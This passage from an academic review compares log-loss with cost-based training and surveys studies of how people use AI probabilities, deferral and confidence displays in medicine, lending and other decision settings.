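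Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed answers that Vodrahalli and colleagues had collected from 471 people on four tasks. People with advice separated the two classes better than the advice alone on only one task, identifying American cities, which also had the best alignment. Four tasks can't establish much, and the pattern is uneven. Alignment was worst when people estimated strangers' incomes from census data, yet their AUC was 79.9%, almost the same as the 80.0% for the advice alone. On paintings, where alignment was much better, people's AUC was nearly five points below that of the advice. The researchers advise caution about their conclusions because they couldn't vary alignment within a task.

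In a later experiment, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) recruited 703 people to play a card game. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. The player then saw a calibrated probability that the card was red and could change their guess. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards the player saw.

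About 100 people played each version, and another 302 supplied data for multicalibration. When a player's first guess was not the best one, the final guess was right at least 15 percentage points more often in the two versions with good alignment. When the researchers kept the worst-aligned version's cards but showed multicalibrated probabilities, the improvement was about 2 points. The evidence for this smaller improvement was strong when the first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong.

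The 2-point result is the better guide to what a developer could gain by correcting a display, because only the displayed number changed. In the larger comparison, the players' own information changed too. In the badly aligned version, the visible cards and the displayed probability were misleading in the same direction, so the display was less likely to reveal a bad guess. Multicalibration also cut the largest alignment error only from 0.20 to 0.12, compared with 0.06 in the unbiased version, so a better correction might achieve more.

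The experiment also raises a doubt about the theory. A player who followed the best rational rule would have done almost equally well in every version, so the theoretical limit can't explain most of the difference in players' results between versions. The players must have had trouble finding the rule.

### Overstated confidence and the charge of deception

Vodrahalli and colleagues drew the opposite lesson from people's difficulties with probabilities and made their advice overconfident. Their adjustment, which resembles Platt scaling, multiplied the log-odds of the advice by one number and added another in the direction of the recommended answer. If the added number is 1, advice barely better than a coin toss appears with a confidence of at least 0.73. The best value for the added number was large, which suggests that people ignored advice unless it looked fairly confident.

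The benefit depended on the quality of the advice. Among the British participants, accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points on paintings, where the advice was right 90% of the time, and by 1.7 points on cities, where it was right 87% of the time. In the team's simulations, the gain fell from 3.1 points to 0.7 as the advice's accuracy fell from 85% to 75%. The paper also describes simple situations in which understating confidence would be best. A developer therefore can't just inflate every score, and would need good data on how their particular users react.

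Even with such data, the practice deceives people, which is a practical problem as well as an ethical one. Suppose a surgeon operates only when the probability that a patient needs surgery is at least 0.9, because an unnecessary operation is nine times as bad as a missed one. If the true probability is 0.8 but the display shows 0.9, the surgeon operates at an expected cost of 1.8, when waiting would have had an expected cost of 0.8. The adjustment therefore harms anyone who trusts the displayed number. Users who get feedback may also learn that a displayed 0.9 is right only 80% of the time, and start to discount it.

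Overstating confidence may also make people careless. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that people respond too little to AI predictions, but also put in less effort when the predictions are confident. Inflating confidence could therefore correct the under-response while reducing effort further.

### Showing less

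A designer can also influence decisions without showing anything false. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, propose showing people only whether the score is above or below a cutoff.

Suppose a loan officer should approve any applicant with at least a 50% chance of repaying, but gives the AI score too little weight and approves only at 70%. If the officer sees the full score, they wrongly refuse everyone between 50% and 70%. If the display shows only that an applicant is above 50%, the officer has to treat everyone in that group alike, and approves them all if their average chance of repaying is, say, 75%. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that when the officer misreads scores and the designer knows what the officer has concluded from the application, a well-chosen cutoff always works better than showing the full score. When the designer doesn't know the officer's conclusion, the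 best cutoff is usually close to the threshold for someone deciding from the AI score alone.

In an experiment, 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience each made 60 decisions about real applications and earned a small bonus for every correct one. They saw no score, the full score, or only whether the score was above a cutoff of 30%, 50% or 70%. The theory being tested favoured the 50% cutoff, which produced the most accurate decisions. Accuracy was 4 percentage points higher than with the full score and 6 points higher than with no score, and decisions were about 7% faster than with the full score. Given the choice, more than half the specialists preferred a yes-or-no signal or no AI to the full score.

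This is good evidence that experienced people can do better with less information, but the setting favoured coarsening. The specialists' own judgements added nothing to the AI score, so the ideal policy was to follow it, and any display that made people follow it more closely would have helped. The bonus was the same for approving a good loan as for refusing a bad one, so the designers knew that the right threshold was 50%. The doctor with the transplant patient has a threshold of 0.03, so knowing only that a score is below 0.1 would not help them decide.

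The results may not carry over to other work. Dreyfuss and Hoong report that Agarwal and colleagues found no benefit from coarsening in their fact-checking experiment. The two studies differed in the task, the participants' experience and the form of the coarse signal, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. Within the loan study, AI assistance helped men nearly four times as much as women. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that choosing a cutoff for each specialist would add another 2.5 points, but this is a prediction from a statistical model.

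Coarsening a probability is easier to defend against the charge of deception than overstating it, because the statement that a score is above 50% is true and users can check it. But coarsening withholds information that could help some users. A tool could reduce this problem by showing the coarse signal first and the full probability on request, although the people who request it may be the ones who misread it.

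### What people learn from the display

The displayed probabilities may also change how people judge cases without the tool. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells were cancerous. They practised on 100 images with the right answers, then made more estimates and saw a network's prediction after each one, and finally judged 120 images without help.

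The network was right about 94% of the time, and each participant saw its predictions in one of three forms. One group saw the original probabilities, which understated the network's accuracy because it had been trained on human probability judgements. A second group saw recalibrated probabilities, mostly close to 0 or 1, and a third saw only the predicted category.

Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their calibration error, measured in squared probability units, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the error in the other groups barely changed. Accuracy improved by about 3 or 4 percentage points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them. Participants had started out far too certain, and those who saw the cautious probabilities gave fewer extreme answers. They may have learned to tone down every answer without learning which cells were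 difficult.

The display that taught people better therefore understated probabilities, the opposite of Vodrahalli and colleagues' adjustment. The two findings are compatible because Vodrahalli's team wanted people to follow good advice immediately, while the other team wanted them to judge well on their own later. A hospital where doctors use a tool every day may care about both goals. But the teaching experiment involved novices and did not test their decisions while they had the network's help, so it gives no reason to show practising doctors understated probabilities.

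### Confidence statements from language models

A language model can state its confidence in an answer in words or numbers, but common training methods do little to make that confidence accurate. Developers often train models with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, and give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Under this scheme, a guess never scores lower than saying "I don't know."

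Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model for an answer and a confidence q, and subtract a squared-error penalty from the reward:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then p². This rises with p, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the method reduced expected calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 compared with ordinary correctness rewards, with almost the same accuracy.

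Log-loss would not work in place of squared error here. An answer with a 30% chance of being right, stated with a confidence of 0.3, would score 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average. An answer certain to be wrong, stated with a confidence of zero, would score 0. The model would score higher by giving such an answer whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues' proof therefore requires a proper scoring rule with an upper limit on the penalty.

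Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the tests used to rank models also reward guessing. They propose stating a confidence target t in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the answer has more than a 75% chance of being right.

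This is again a decision threshold, and the score depends only on which side of it the model's confidence falls. An answer with a 76% chance of being right and one with a 99% chance look the same to the user. Damani and colleagues train the model to give a numerical confidence, which lets users set their own thresholds, but they have to interpret the number correctly. Neither paper tests whether people make better decisions with the results.

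## Whether the loss still matters for flexible models

With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, decisions are equally good whether costs are applied after training or included in the loss. Supporters of the two methods disagree about what happens when data is limited or the model is less flexible.

If supporters of ex post adjustment are right, cost-based training should lose its advantage as models become more flexible, because flexible models are less misspecified. Log-loss should then do better, since it uses more of the information in the data. Supporters of cost-based training expect its advantage to shrink but not disappear. Even a large network is trained with limited data and computing time, so it still makes errors, and the loss can influence where they occur.

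Experiments with neural networks complicate both predictions, because class weights can lose their effect during training.

### How weights fade

Suppose a blood test gives readings of 1 and 2 for two healthy patients and 4 and 5 for two sick ones. A logistic regression on these readings sets the log-odds of sickness to slope × (reading − boundary), so a patient at the boundary gets a score of 0.5. Any boundary between 2 and 4 separates the classes. Once training reaches such a boundary, a steeper slope always lowers the log-loss, so the slope keeps growing as long as training continues.

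Extra weight on the sick patients moves the boundary towards lower readings, but less so as the slope grows. The table gives the boundary with the lowest weighted log-loss at each slope.

| Slope | Equal weights | 9-to-1 weights | 99-to-1 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 2.78 | 2.53 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 2.95 | 2.89 |
| 50 | 3.00 | 2.98 | 2.95 |

For a confident and correct score, log-loss is about e^(−m), where m is the log-odds in favour of the true label. Multiplying this loss by 9 has the same effect as subtracting 2.2 from m. This shift matters when m is 3 but hardly at all when m is 50. For any positive weights, the boundary therefore tends to 3, halfway between the nearest healthy and sick patients. This is the max-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest case on either side.

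Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) prove in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that gradient descent reaches this limit for linear models on separable data, for any weights within fixed positive bounds. Convergence is slow. Their bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/log t after t training steps, so it takes a million steps to reach half the bound at 1,000 steps. If the classes overlap and the model can't separate them, the weights permanently affect the boundary.

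The effect of a cutoff applied to the raw scores after training fades in the same way. With equal weights and a slope of 2, lowering the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.1 moves the boundary from 3 to 1.90. With a slope of 20, the boundary moves only to 2.89. Fading alone is therefore not an argument for ex post adjustment. But a developer can restore the cutoff's proper effect by recalibrating the scores on cases the network has not trained on, where the classes usually overlap.

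### Cats, dogs and paraphrases

Byrd and Lipton (2018) were the first to report this fading in experiments on deep networks, in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 pictures of each and weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the networks labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear effect.

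The differently weighted networks also tended to agree about individual pictures. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave a test picture the same label, compared with 78% of networks that had the same weighting but different random starting parameters. The comparison slightly favours the weightings because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote of nine networks for each weighting, which removes some of the randomness.

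They then gave 5% of the training pictures in each class the wrong label. The classes now overlapped, so the weights should have affected the best decision for some pictures. But the network could memorise the wrong labels, and the weights still had little effect.

An L2 penalty preserved some of the weights' effect by keeping the scores from becoming so extreme. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton object that the effect of the weights then depends on the strength of the penalty, which has nothing to do with the costs of errors. In the blood-test example, with weights of 9 to 1, the boundary is 2.37 if the penalty holds the slope at 2, and 2.78 if it holds the slope at 5.

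Stopping early also preserves the effect, which matters for classifiers built from pretrained models. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four passes through the training data, but with the more extreme weights, the share of pairs it labelled as paraphrases took more than 100 passes to settle. So at the usual stopping point, class weights still change the classifier's decisions, by an amount that depends on when training stops. Fading probably doesn't explain the X-ray results either, since Autor and colleagues got their best results within the first ten passes.

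These experiments measured how many cases a network assigned to each class, not the cost of its decisions. They show that class weights are an unreliable way to control a large network, but they don't show that log-loss with an adjusted cutoff lowers costs.

### Changing the margin instead

Weights keep their effect if the loss falls more slowly than e^(−m) as a correct score becomes more confident. If the loss were 1/m, multiplying it by 9 would be the same as dividing m by 9, which still matters when m is large. If we count only the two patients nearest the boundary, the best boundary with 9-to-1 weights would then be 2.5 at every slope.

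*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proves that weights have a lasting effect on linear classifiers trained with losses of this kind. Its experiments used neural networks that fit their training data perfectly, and such losses also helped these networks cope when the data changed between training and use.

A developer can also multiply the log-odds by a different constant for each class. If the constant for healthy patients is three times the one for sick patients, the boundary again tends to 2.5, which leaves a margin three times as wide on the sick side as on the healthy side. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) describes work by Kini and colleagues on the vector-scaling loss, which uses such constants so that its effect does not fade as the effect of ordinary weights does.

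Both methods let developers control the boundary, but neither ensures that it is in the right place for the costs. With a loss of 1/m³, weights of 9 to 1 would put the boundary at 2.73 instead of 2.5. The costs are the same for both boundaries, so a developer would have to check the decisions on held-out cases to find out which is better.

### When estimating first wins

Researchers in operations research compare the same two approaches under different names. Estimate-then-optimise corresponds to ex post adjustment, and integrated training to decision-focused learning.

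*Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) gives a simple example in which the model has the right form. A single feature runs from −1 to 1, the best decision changes at 0, and a wrong decision costs more the further the feature is from 0. The model has to estimate only the point where the decision changes. In simulations with up to 2,048 cases, the extra cost fell in proportion to 1/n with estimate-then-optimise, where n is the number of cases, and roughly in proportion to 1/n^(2/3) with integrated training. Cutting the extra cost to a tenth would therefore take ten times as much data with estimate-then-optimise and about 32 times as much with integrated training.

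Two cutoffs between the same pair of neighbouring cases lead to identical decisions on the training data, so integrated training provides no basis for selecting one over the other. This makes it slower than estimation, which uses the size of every outcome, including those far from the cutoff.

Hu and colleagues prove a general result that includes yes-or-no classification. The rates depend on a number α, which is larger when fewer cases are close to a tie between two decisions. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound on the extra cost shrinks as 1/n^((1+α)/2) for estimate-then-optimise and as 1/n^((1+α)/(2+α)) for integrated training. If α is 0, the rates are the same. If cases are spread smoothly across the threshold, α is typically 1, which gives the rates in the example. The result requires a model of limited complexity that can represent the truth, and estimates that are accurate for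 individual cases as well as on average.

Elmachtoub, who helped introduce the SPO loss, later reached a similar conclusion for decisions on a continuous scale, such as how much stock to order. In *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) prove that with a correct model and enough data, estimating first is better in the sense that integrated training is at least as likely to exceed any given level of extra cost.

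### When integrated training wins

If the model is misspecified, the order reverses. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that, as the amount of data grows, the extra cost of integrated training converges to a level no higher than that of estimate-then-optimise. The two levels can be equal, as in the spiral example at a threshold of 0.5, where no other loss could have improved on log-loss.

This theory doesn't settle the question for large networks. It assumes that the best decision changes smoothly with the parameters, but a decision about whether to treat changes suddenly at a threshold. The result for correct models also doesn't cover over-parameterised models, in which many different sets of parameters lead to the same decisions.

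When a model has the wrong form, more data shifts the comparison toward cost-based training, while more flexibility shifts it toward log-loss. Suppose a linear model has the wrong form, and its extra cost per patient is 0.020 + 2/n with log-loss and 0.010 + 10/n with cost-based training. With 200 cases, log-loss is better, at 0.030 compared with 0.060. The methods are equal at 800 cases, and with 10,000 cost-based training is better, at 0.011 compared with 0.020. Extra data reduces the noise but not the misspecification, which is consistent with Dmochowski and colleagues' finding that cost-based training helped linear models more on their larger datasets than on the smallest. If the developer uses the extra data to fit a more flexible model instead, the misspecification shrinks and log-loss may be better again.

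Hu and colleagues show this in an experiment on finding the cheapest route through a grid. The true costs were a complicated function of five features. They trained three kinds of model on 50 to 1,000 cases, using least squares for estimate-then-optimise and SPO+ for integrated training.

| Model | Method with lower extra cost |
|---|---|
| Linear, with every term in the true formula | Estimate-then-optimise |
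| Linear, with only the five original features | Integrated training |
| Flexible kernel model | Estimate-then-optimise |

Integrated training got the most out of the simple model, but the resulting decisions could still be poor. Estimating first did almost as well with the kernel model, which could only approximate the correct formula, as it did with the formula itself. Changing the model therefore helped more than changing the loss. One caveat is that SPO+ with the kernel model required so much computation that the researchers had to use a less exact training method above 500 cases.

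### A comparison on nine business datasets

Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022) ran the broadest test on real data in *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?*. They used nine public datasets, ranging from 7,032 to 590,540 cases, on fraud, direct marketing, service cancellations and credit scoring. The cost of an error varied from case to case, for example with the amount of a payment.

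They trained logistic regressions, neural networks with one hidden layer, and boosted trees, each with three losses: plain log-loss, log-loss with case weights, and the smoothed decision cost that Dmochowski and colleagues also tested. They compared nine ways of choosing the cutoff. The table gives the average savings for each combination of model and loss, using the best cutoff method for that combination. A value of 1 means perfect decisions, and 0 means no improvement on the cheaper of flagging everyone and flagging no one.

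| Model | Log-loss | Case-weighted log-loss | Smoothed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Neural network | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Boosted trees | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

Putting costs into the loss helped only logistic regression, and only slightly. The more flexible models did best with plain log-loss and a cutoff calculated from each case's costs. They also did better than any version of logistic regression, so a bank that could use boosted trees would gain more from switching models than from changing the loss.

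The choice of cutoff mattered much more. With a cutoff of 0.5, the log-loss models' savings fell to between 0.06 and 0.13. Case-weighted models also did badly, with savings of 0.13 to 0.30, when the researchers applied the cost-based cutoff to the models' uncalibrated scores, because this counts the costs twice.

The differences between losses are small, and Vanderschueren and colleagues don't report a significance test for them. Choosing the best cutoff method after seeing the results also overstates the performance of every combination. The study didn't include tailored losses, and the smoothed cost isn't a proper scoring rule. Before recalibration, the squared error of the smoothed-cost models was 0.19 to 0.24, compared with 0.07 for the log-loss models. The results support log-loss over the two alternatives tested, but they don't show that it beats every way of using costs in training.

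### Small samples and newer networks

Finocchiaro and colleagues found a clearer advantage for cost-based losses when they limited both the model and the data. They drew 500 cases from each dataset and repeated the experiment 100 times. Adjusting the cutoff after log-loss training reduced decision costs on two-class problems, but models trained on the costs still did better. On problems with more than two classes, the adjustment made decisions worse.

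Part of this gap may come from how the researchers chose the cutoffs. They searched for them using the data, and suggest that this search is difficult when there are several classes. A developer who knows the costs can instead calculate the best action from the probabilities. The experiment shows that cost-based training can help small models, but it may therefore exaggerate the advantage of this training over well-executed adjustment after training.

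Results with neural networks are less favourable to decision-based losses. *Performance and Interaction Assessment of Neural Network Architectures and Bivariate Smart Predict-Then-Optimize* reports that networks trained only on SPO loss did not consistently make the lowest-cost decisions. Well-tuned networks learned very similar patterns from the features under SPO loss and squared error, and changing the loss mainly affected the constants that each layer adds. If the loss changes little else, a developer may be able to get much of the benefit by adjusting the output after training. In the research on human review, the gains from Wilder and colleagues' joint training also shrank with larger networks, and Bansal and colleagues' team training raised the real payoff only on synthetic data.

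A fair test of fine-tuned classifiers should start every method from the same pretrained model and give each the same computing time. *From Prediction to Decision* (2026) uses this design for transformers that read sequences of financial events. It compares log-loss with cost-based cutoffs, class weights, oversampling and direct training on the value of decisions, in fraud cases where the stakes depend on the amount. The test data comes from new clients, so the comparison doesn't measure how well each method works when fraud changes over time.

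### Choosing by model and data

When a table has only a few hundred cases and a logistic model is plausible, log-loss wastes less information than a loss tailored to the decision costs. If plots or held-out cases show that the model is wrong near the decision threshold, a tailored loss is worth testing, but the developer needs enough cases near that threshold to measure the difference. With thousands of cases, boosted trees trained on log-loss are a better choice than a linear model trained on a tailored loss.

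Some organisations need a model simple enough for an auditor to check by hand, such as a short scoring formula or a shallow tree. They can't remove misspecification by switching to a larger model, so the argument for putting costs into training is strongest here. Buja and colleagues' gain on the Pima records came from a linear model of this kind. However, the probabilities from a model trained this way could mislead a reviewer who has a different threshold in mind.

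For large networks, the evidence favours training with log-loss, recalibrating on held-out cases and basing the cutoff on costs. The effect of class weights may fade or depend on when training stops. But when only the last layer of a pretrained network is fine-tuned, that layer is a linear model on fixed features. If there are many more cases than features, the layer usually can't separate the classes, so the weights keep their effect. *Thumb on the Scale* studies how to choose weights in this setting.

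When the data changes between training and use, the best remedy depends on what has changed. If a disease becomes more common but sick patients and healthy patients each look the same as before, arithmetic can correct calibrated scores. A rise in prevalence from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds by 5.2, so a score of 0.10 becomes 0.37. If the clinic starts to see many patients of a kind that was rare in training, a limited model may need extra weight on similar cases. In a network that can separate its training data, those weights would need a loss that falls more slowly than log-loss to have much effect.

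None of these experiments compares a large network trained on a tailored loss with one trained on log-loss and then recalibrated. That comparison would be more informative than further comparisons with class weights, because tailored losses and recalibration are both meant to produce true probabilities. It should also include a review region between two cutoffs. The experiments here measured automatic decisions, and a loss that improves decisions at one cutoff may not improve the choice of cases for review.

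## Whether people accept and override as the methods assume

Whatever loss a developer chooses, human review helps only if people respond to the scores roughly as expected. The methods for review and deferral make up to four assumptions about this:

- People accept a recommendation when its confidence is above a fixed threshold, and work the case themselves when it is below.
- They take the displayed probability at face value.
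- When they decide a case themselves, they decide it as they would have without the classifier.
- Their accuracy on a given kind of case stays the same whatever other cases they receive.

Bansal and colleagues' team training relies on the first three assumptions. Deferral methods depend on the last two, because they learn from decisions that people made alone and usually on a full mix of cases. Recalibrating the displayed probabilities helps most if the second assumption is true.

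### Results across many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that each measured how well people did alone, AI did alone and the two did together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In tasks that required a choice between fixed options, the shortfall was 0.27.

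In more than 95% of the human-AI systems that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. These teams did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than people (an effect size of 0.54), but did better than people alone when people were better than the AI (0.46). One of the pooled studies used the same interface for two tasks on which the AI was right 73% of the time. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. When classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

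If people had accepted every recommendation about the hotel reviews, they would have been right 73% of the time. Their overrides must therefore have replaced more right answers than wrong ones.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) update their earlier analysis, covering only generative AI. They report 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. Only 171 of the results included the AI's performance alone, and in these, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Newer AI has therefore not removed the shortfall, although these studies cover many tasks besides reviewing a classifier's output.

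AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Both analyses measure only how well teams performed, so they can't show which of the four assumptions failed.

### A fixed threshold for acceptance

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans in an American hospital system that introduced an AI tool at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. The tool checks scans for blood clots in the lungs and shows an alert if it finds one. Radiologists agreed with 97% of the tool's negative results and 84% of its alerts.

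The radiologists rejected 30% of alerts in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate was stable. A developer who trained a model on acceptance data from the first year would have expected two and a half times as many rejections as occurred in the second. The radiologists may have learned that the alerts were reliable, or they may have stopped checking them carefully, and the study can't show which. The tool's interface also improved over the period.

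Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of the alerts and others accepted nearly all of them. The same acceptance rate could also come from different habits. Radiologists who moved the cursor over 8% of the alerts and those who moved it over 45% both agreed with 81% of the alerts, while those in between agreed with 91%. The 8% group may have been ignoring the tool, and the 45% group may have been checking it closely.

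The study provides little evidence about which overrides were right. When radiologists diagnosed a clot against the tool's advice and the patient had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the tool agreed in 54% of cases that the later scan showed no clot. But a clot present at first could have dissolved under treatment, and only 3.8% of all patients returned for a scan.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) has better evidence on the quality of overrides. It studies a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff from August 2016 saw a risk score from 1 to 20 when they decided whether to investigate a call. For the highest-risk cases, they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. A technical fault made some of the displayed scores wrong. The researchers later calculated what the tool should have shown, using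 records of 11,802 calls from before and after its introduction.

Staff didn't just apply a cutoff to the displayed score. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families in the first group, compared with 15% in the second, so the extra investigations were mostly well chosen. Staff were less successful at overriding scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls the tool labelled highest-risk, and 57% of those that should not have had the label.

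De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the successful overrides partly to the information available to staff, who heard the call and could see the family's records. Staff had also done the job before the tool existed. The fault may have made the errors easier to catch, because it often replaced a family's history with zeros while the correct history was still in the database. Staff may have no such evidence of a classifier's ordinary errors.

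Whether people accept a model's prediction also depends on how confident they are in their own answer. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether photographs from the Serengeti contained an animal. Showing a model's prediction increased agreement with it by 11.6 percentage points when people were unsure of their own answer, and by 4.5 points when they were confident. This supports Mahmood and colleagues' weights, which depend on people's confidence in their own answers, more than Bansal and colleagues' threshold, which depends only on the model's confidence.

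Bansal and colleagues' objective therefore can't be used in its original form. A developer could replace its sharp threshold with a measured probability of acceptance, as TeamRules does, but would have to measure that probability again as people gain experience. Ex post adjustment and deferral don't need an acceptance threshold when the software decides the remaining cases itself.

### Taking probabilities at face value

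*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, first reported in 2023, in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI's probabilities, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The combined judgement of five experienced radiologists served as the correct answer. Seeing the clinical history improved the participants' average accuracy, but seeing the AI's probabilities didn't, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them.

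The radiologists took the AI's advice into account, since their own probabilities moved towards it. The advice improved their assessments when the AI was confident and worsened them when it was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure, but made the assessments of confident ones worse. Agarwal and colleagues found that two errors together best explained this pattern. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own although both came from the same X-ray.

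These errors have different effects. Suppose a radiologist's own reading gives odds of disease of 1 to 4 (a probability of 0.20), and the AI has independent evidence that should multiply those odds by 9. The correct probability is then 0.69. A radiologist who gives the evidence half its proper weight in log-odds multiplies the odds by 3 and arrives at 0.43, which is too low but still better than 0.20.

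Now suppose the radiologist and the AI both respond to the same shadow, which justifies odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.80. The radiologist already had the right estimate before seeing the AI's answer. Treating that answer as new evidence, even at half weight, doubles the odds to 8 to 1 and raises the probability to 0.89, which is too high. The researchers prove that underweighting the AI's answer can't by itself make assistance harmful, but that ignoring the overlap in information can. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same error in theory and finds that whether assistance improves or impairs decisions depends partly on how much information the human and the AI share.

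Other studies also find that people underweight AI advice. One is *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which reanalyses the radiologists' data. The cause is less clear. In the fact-checking experiment of Agarwal and colleagues, online participants gave the AI's probabilities about the right weight but trusted their own judgement too much. Overstating the AI's confidence could correct for this when such people disagree with the AI, but it would make them even more overconfident when they agree with it.

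Recalibration is still worthwhile, because even a careful user starts from a poor estimate if the number is wrong. But a correct number doesn't ensure a correct decision, and in the 2024 meta-analysis, showing the AI's confidence did not significantly change team performance. Multicalibration also combines the score with the person's opinion before showing them the result, but it will still fail if they then adjust the result for that same opinion, which counts the opinion twice.

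The radiologists' errors are also a reason to prefer deferral. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most patients should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the physician Eric Topol made a similar case in a 2025 editorial. They want a clear separation of roles between AI and radiologists, according to RSNA (2025), the radiological society whose journal published the editorial.

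### Deciding as if the tool were absent

Under deferral, the person usually knows that the software has left the decision to them. Bondi and colleagues tested whether this knowledge matters. They showed each participant 80 photographs that their model would have deferred, chosen so that the model was right about half of them. With each photograph, participants saw no message, a statement that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both the statement and the prediction.

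Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when they learned only that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that learning of the deferral made people concentrate harder. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy overall. Compared with no message, a wrong prediction reduced accuracy by 8.7 percentage points and a right one raised it by 5.1. If these effects stayed the same, the model would have to be right on more than about 63% of the photographs it deferred for showing its prediction to help. It was right on 57.7% of them before the researchers balanced the sample.

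A larger experiment with clinicians had a less encouraging result. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, recruited 259 clinicians who care for hospital patients with breathing failure. These patients can have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, each with its own treatment. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the system withheld every wrong prediction and a few right ones, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you".

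The table gives the results for the conditions on which the AI was wrong or withheld its prediction.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Missed treatments | Unnecessary treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding wrong predictions prevented the rise in unnecessary treatments but not the rise in missed ones. Clinicians may have read the message shown in place of a prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. They could also see the AI's other predictions for the same patient, which may have drawn their attention away from the condition with no prediction. A tool that makes a single yes-or-no prediction, like the one in the Serengeti experiment, doesn't create this distraction.

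Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by only 2 among those who had. The experienced group also contained more physicians and older people, so experience may not be the cause of the difference. Clinicians always did the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain part of the change. The overall fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant.

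Deferral can survive this failure if the developer measures people's accuracy with the actual message on the screen. Records of unaided decisions aren't enough.

### A swayed reader in the screening example

In the screening example, a miss costs 9, a false alarm costs 1 and a review costs 0.3. With a perfect reader, it is best to review scores from 0.033 to 0.70. Suppose instead that the reader sees a recommendation, "healthy" below a score of 0.1 and "sick" above it, and follows it in 20% of the cases where it is wrong, but is otherwise always right.

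A share of 20% is realistic. In the Serengeti experiment, showing people a wrong prediction removed about 17% of the right answers they would otherwise have given. The clinicians' fall from 62% to 50% was a loss of about 19%.

Below 0.1, the recommendation is wrong if the patient is sick. Review then costs 0.3 + 0.2 × 9p, while clearing the patient costs 9p. Review is cheaper when

p > 0.3 / (9 × 0.8) = 0.042.

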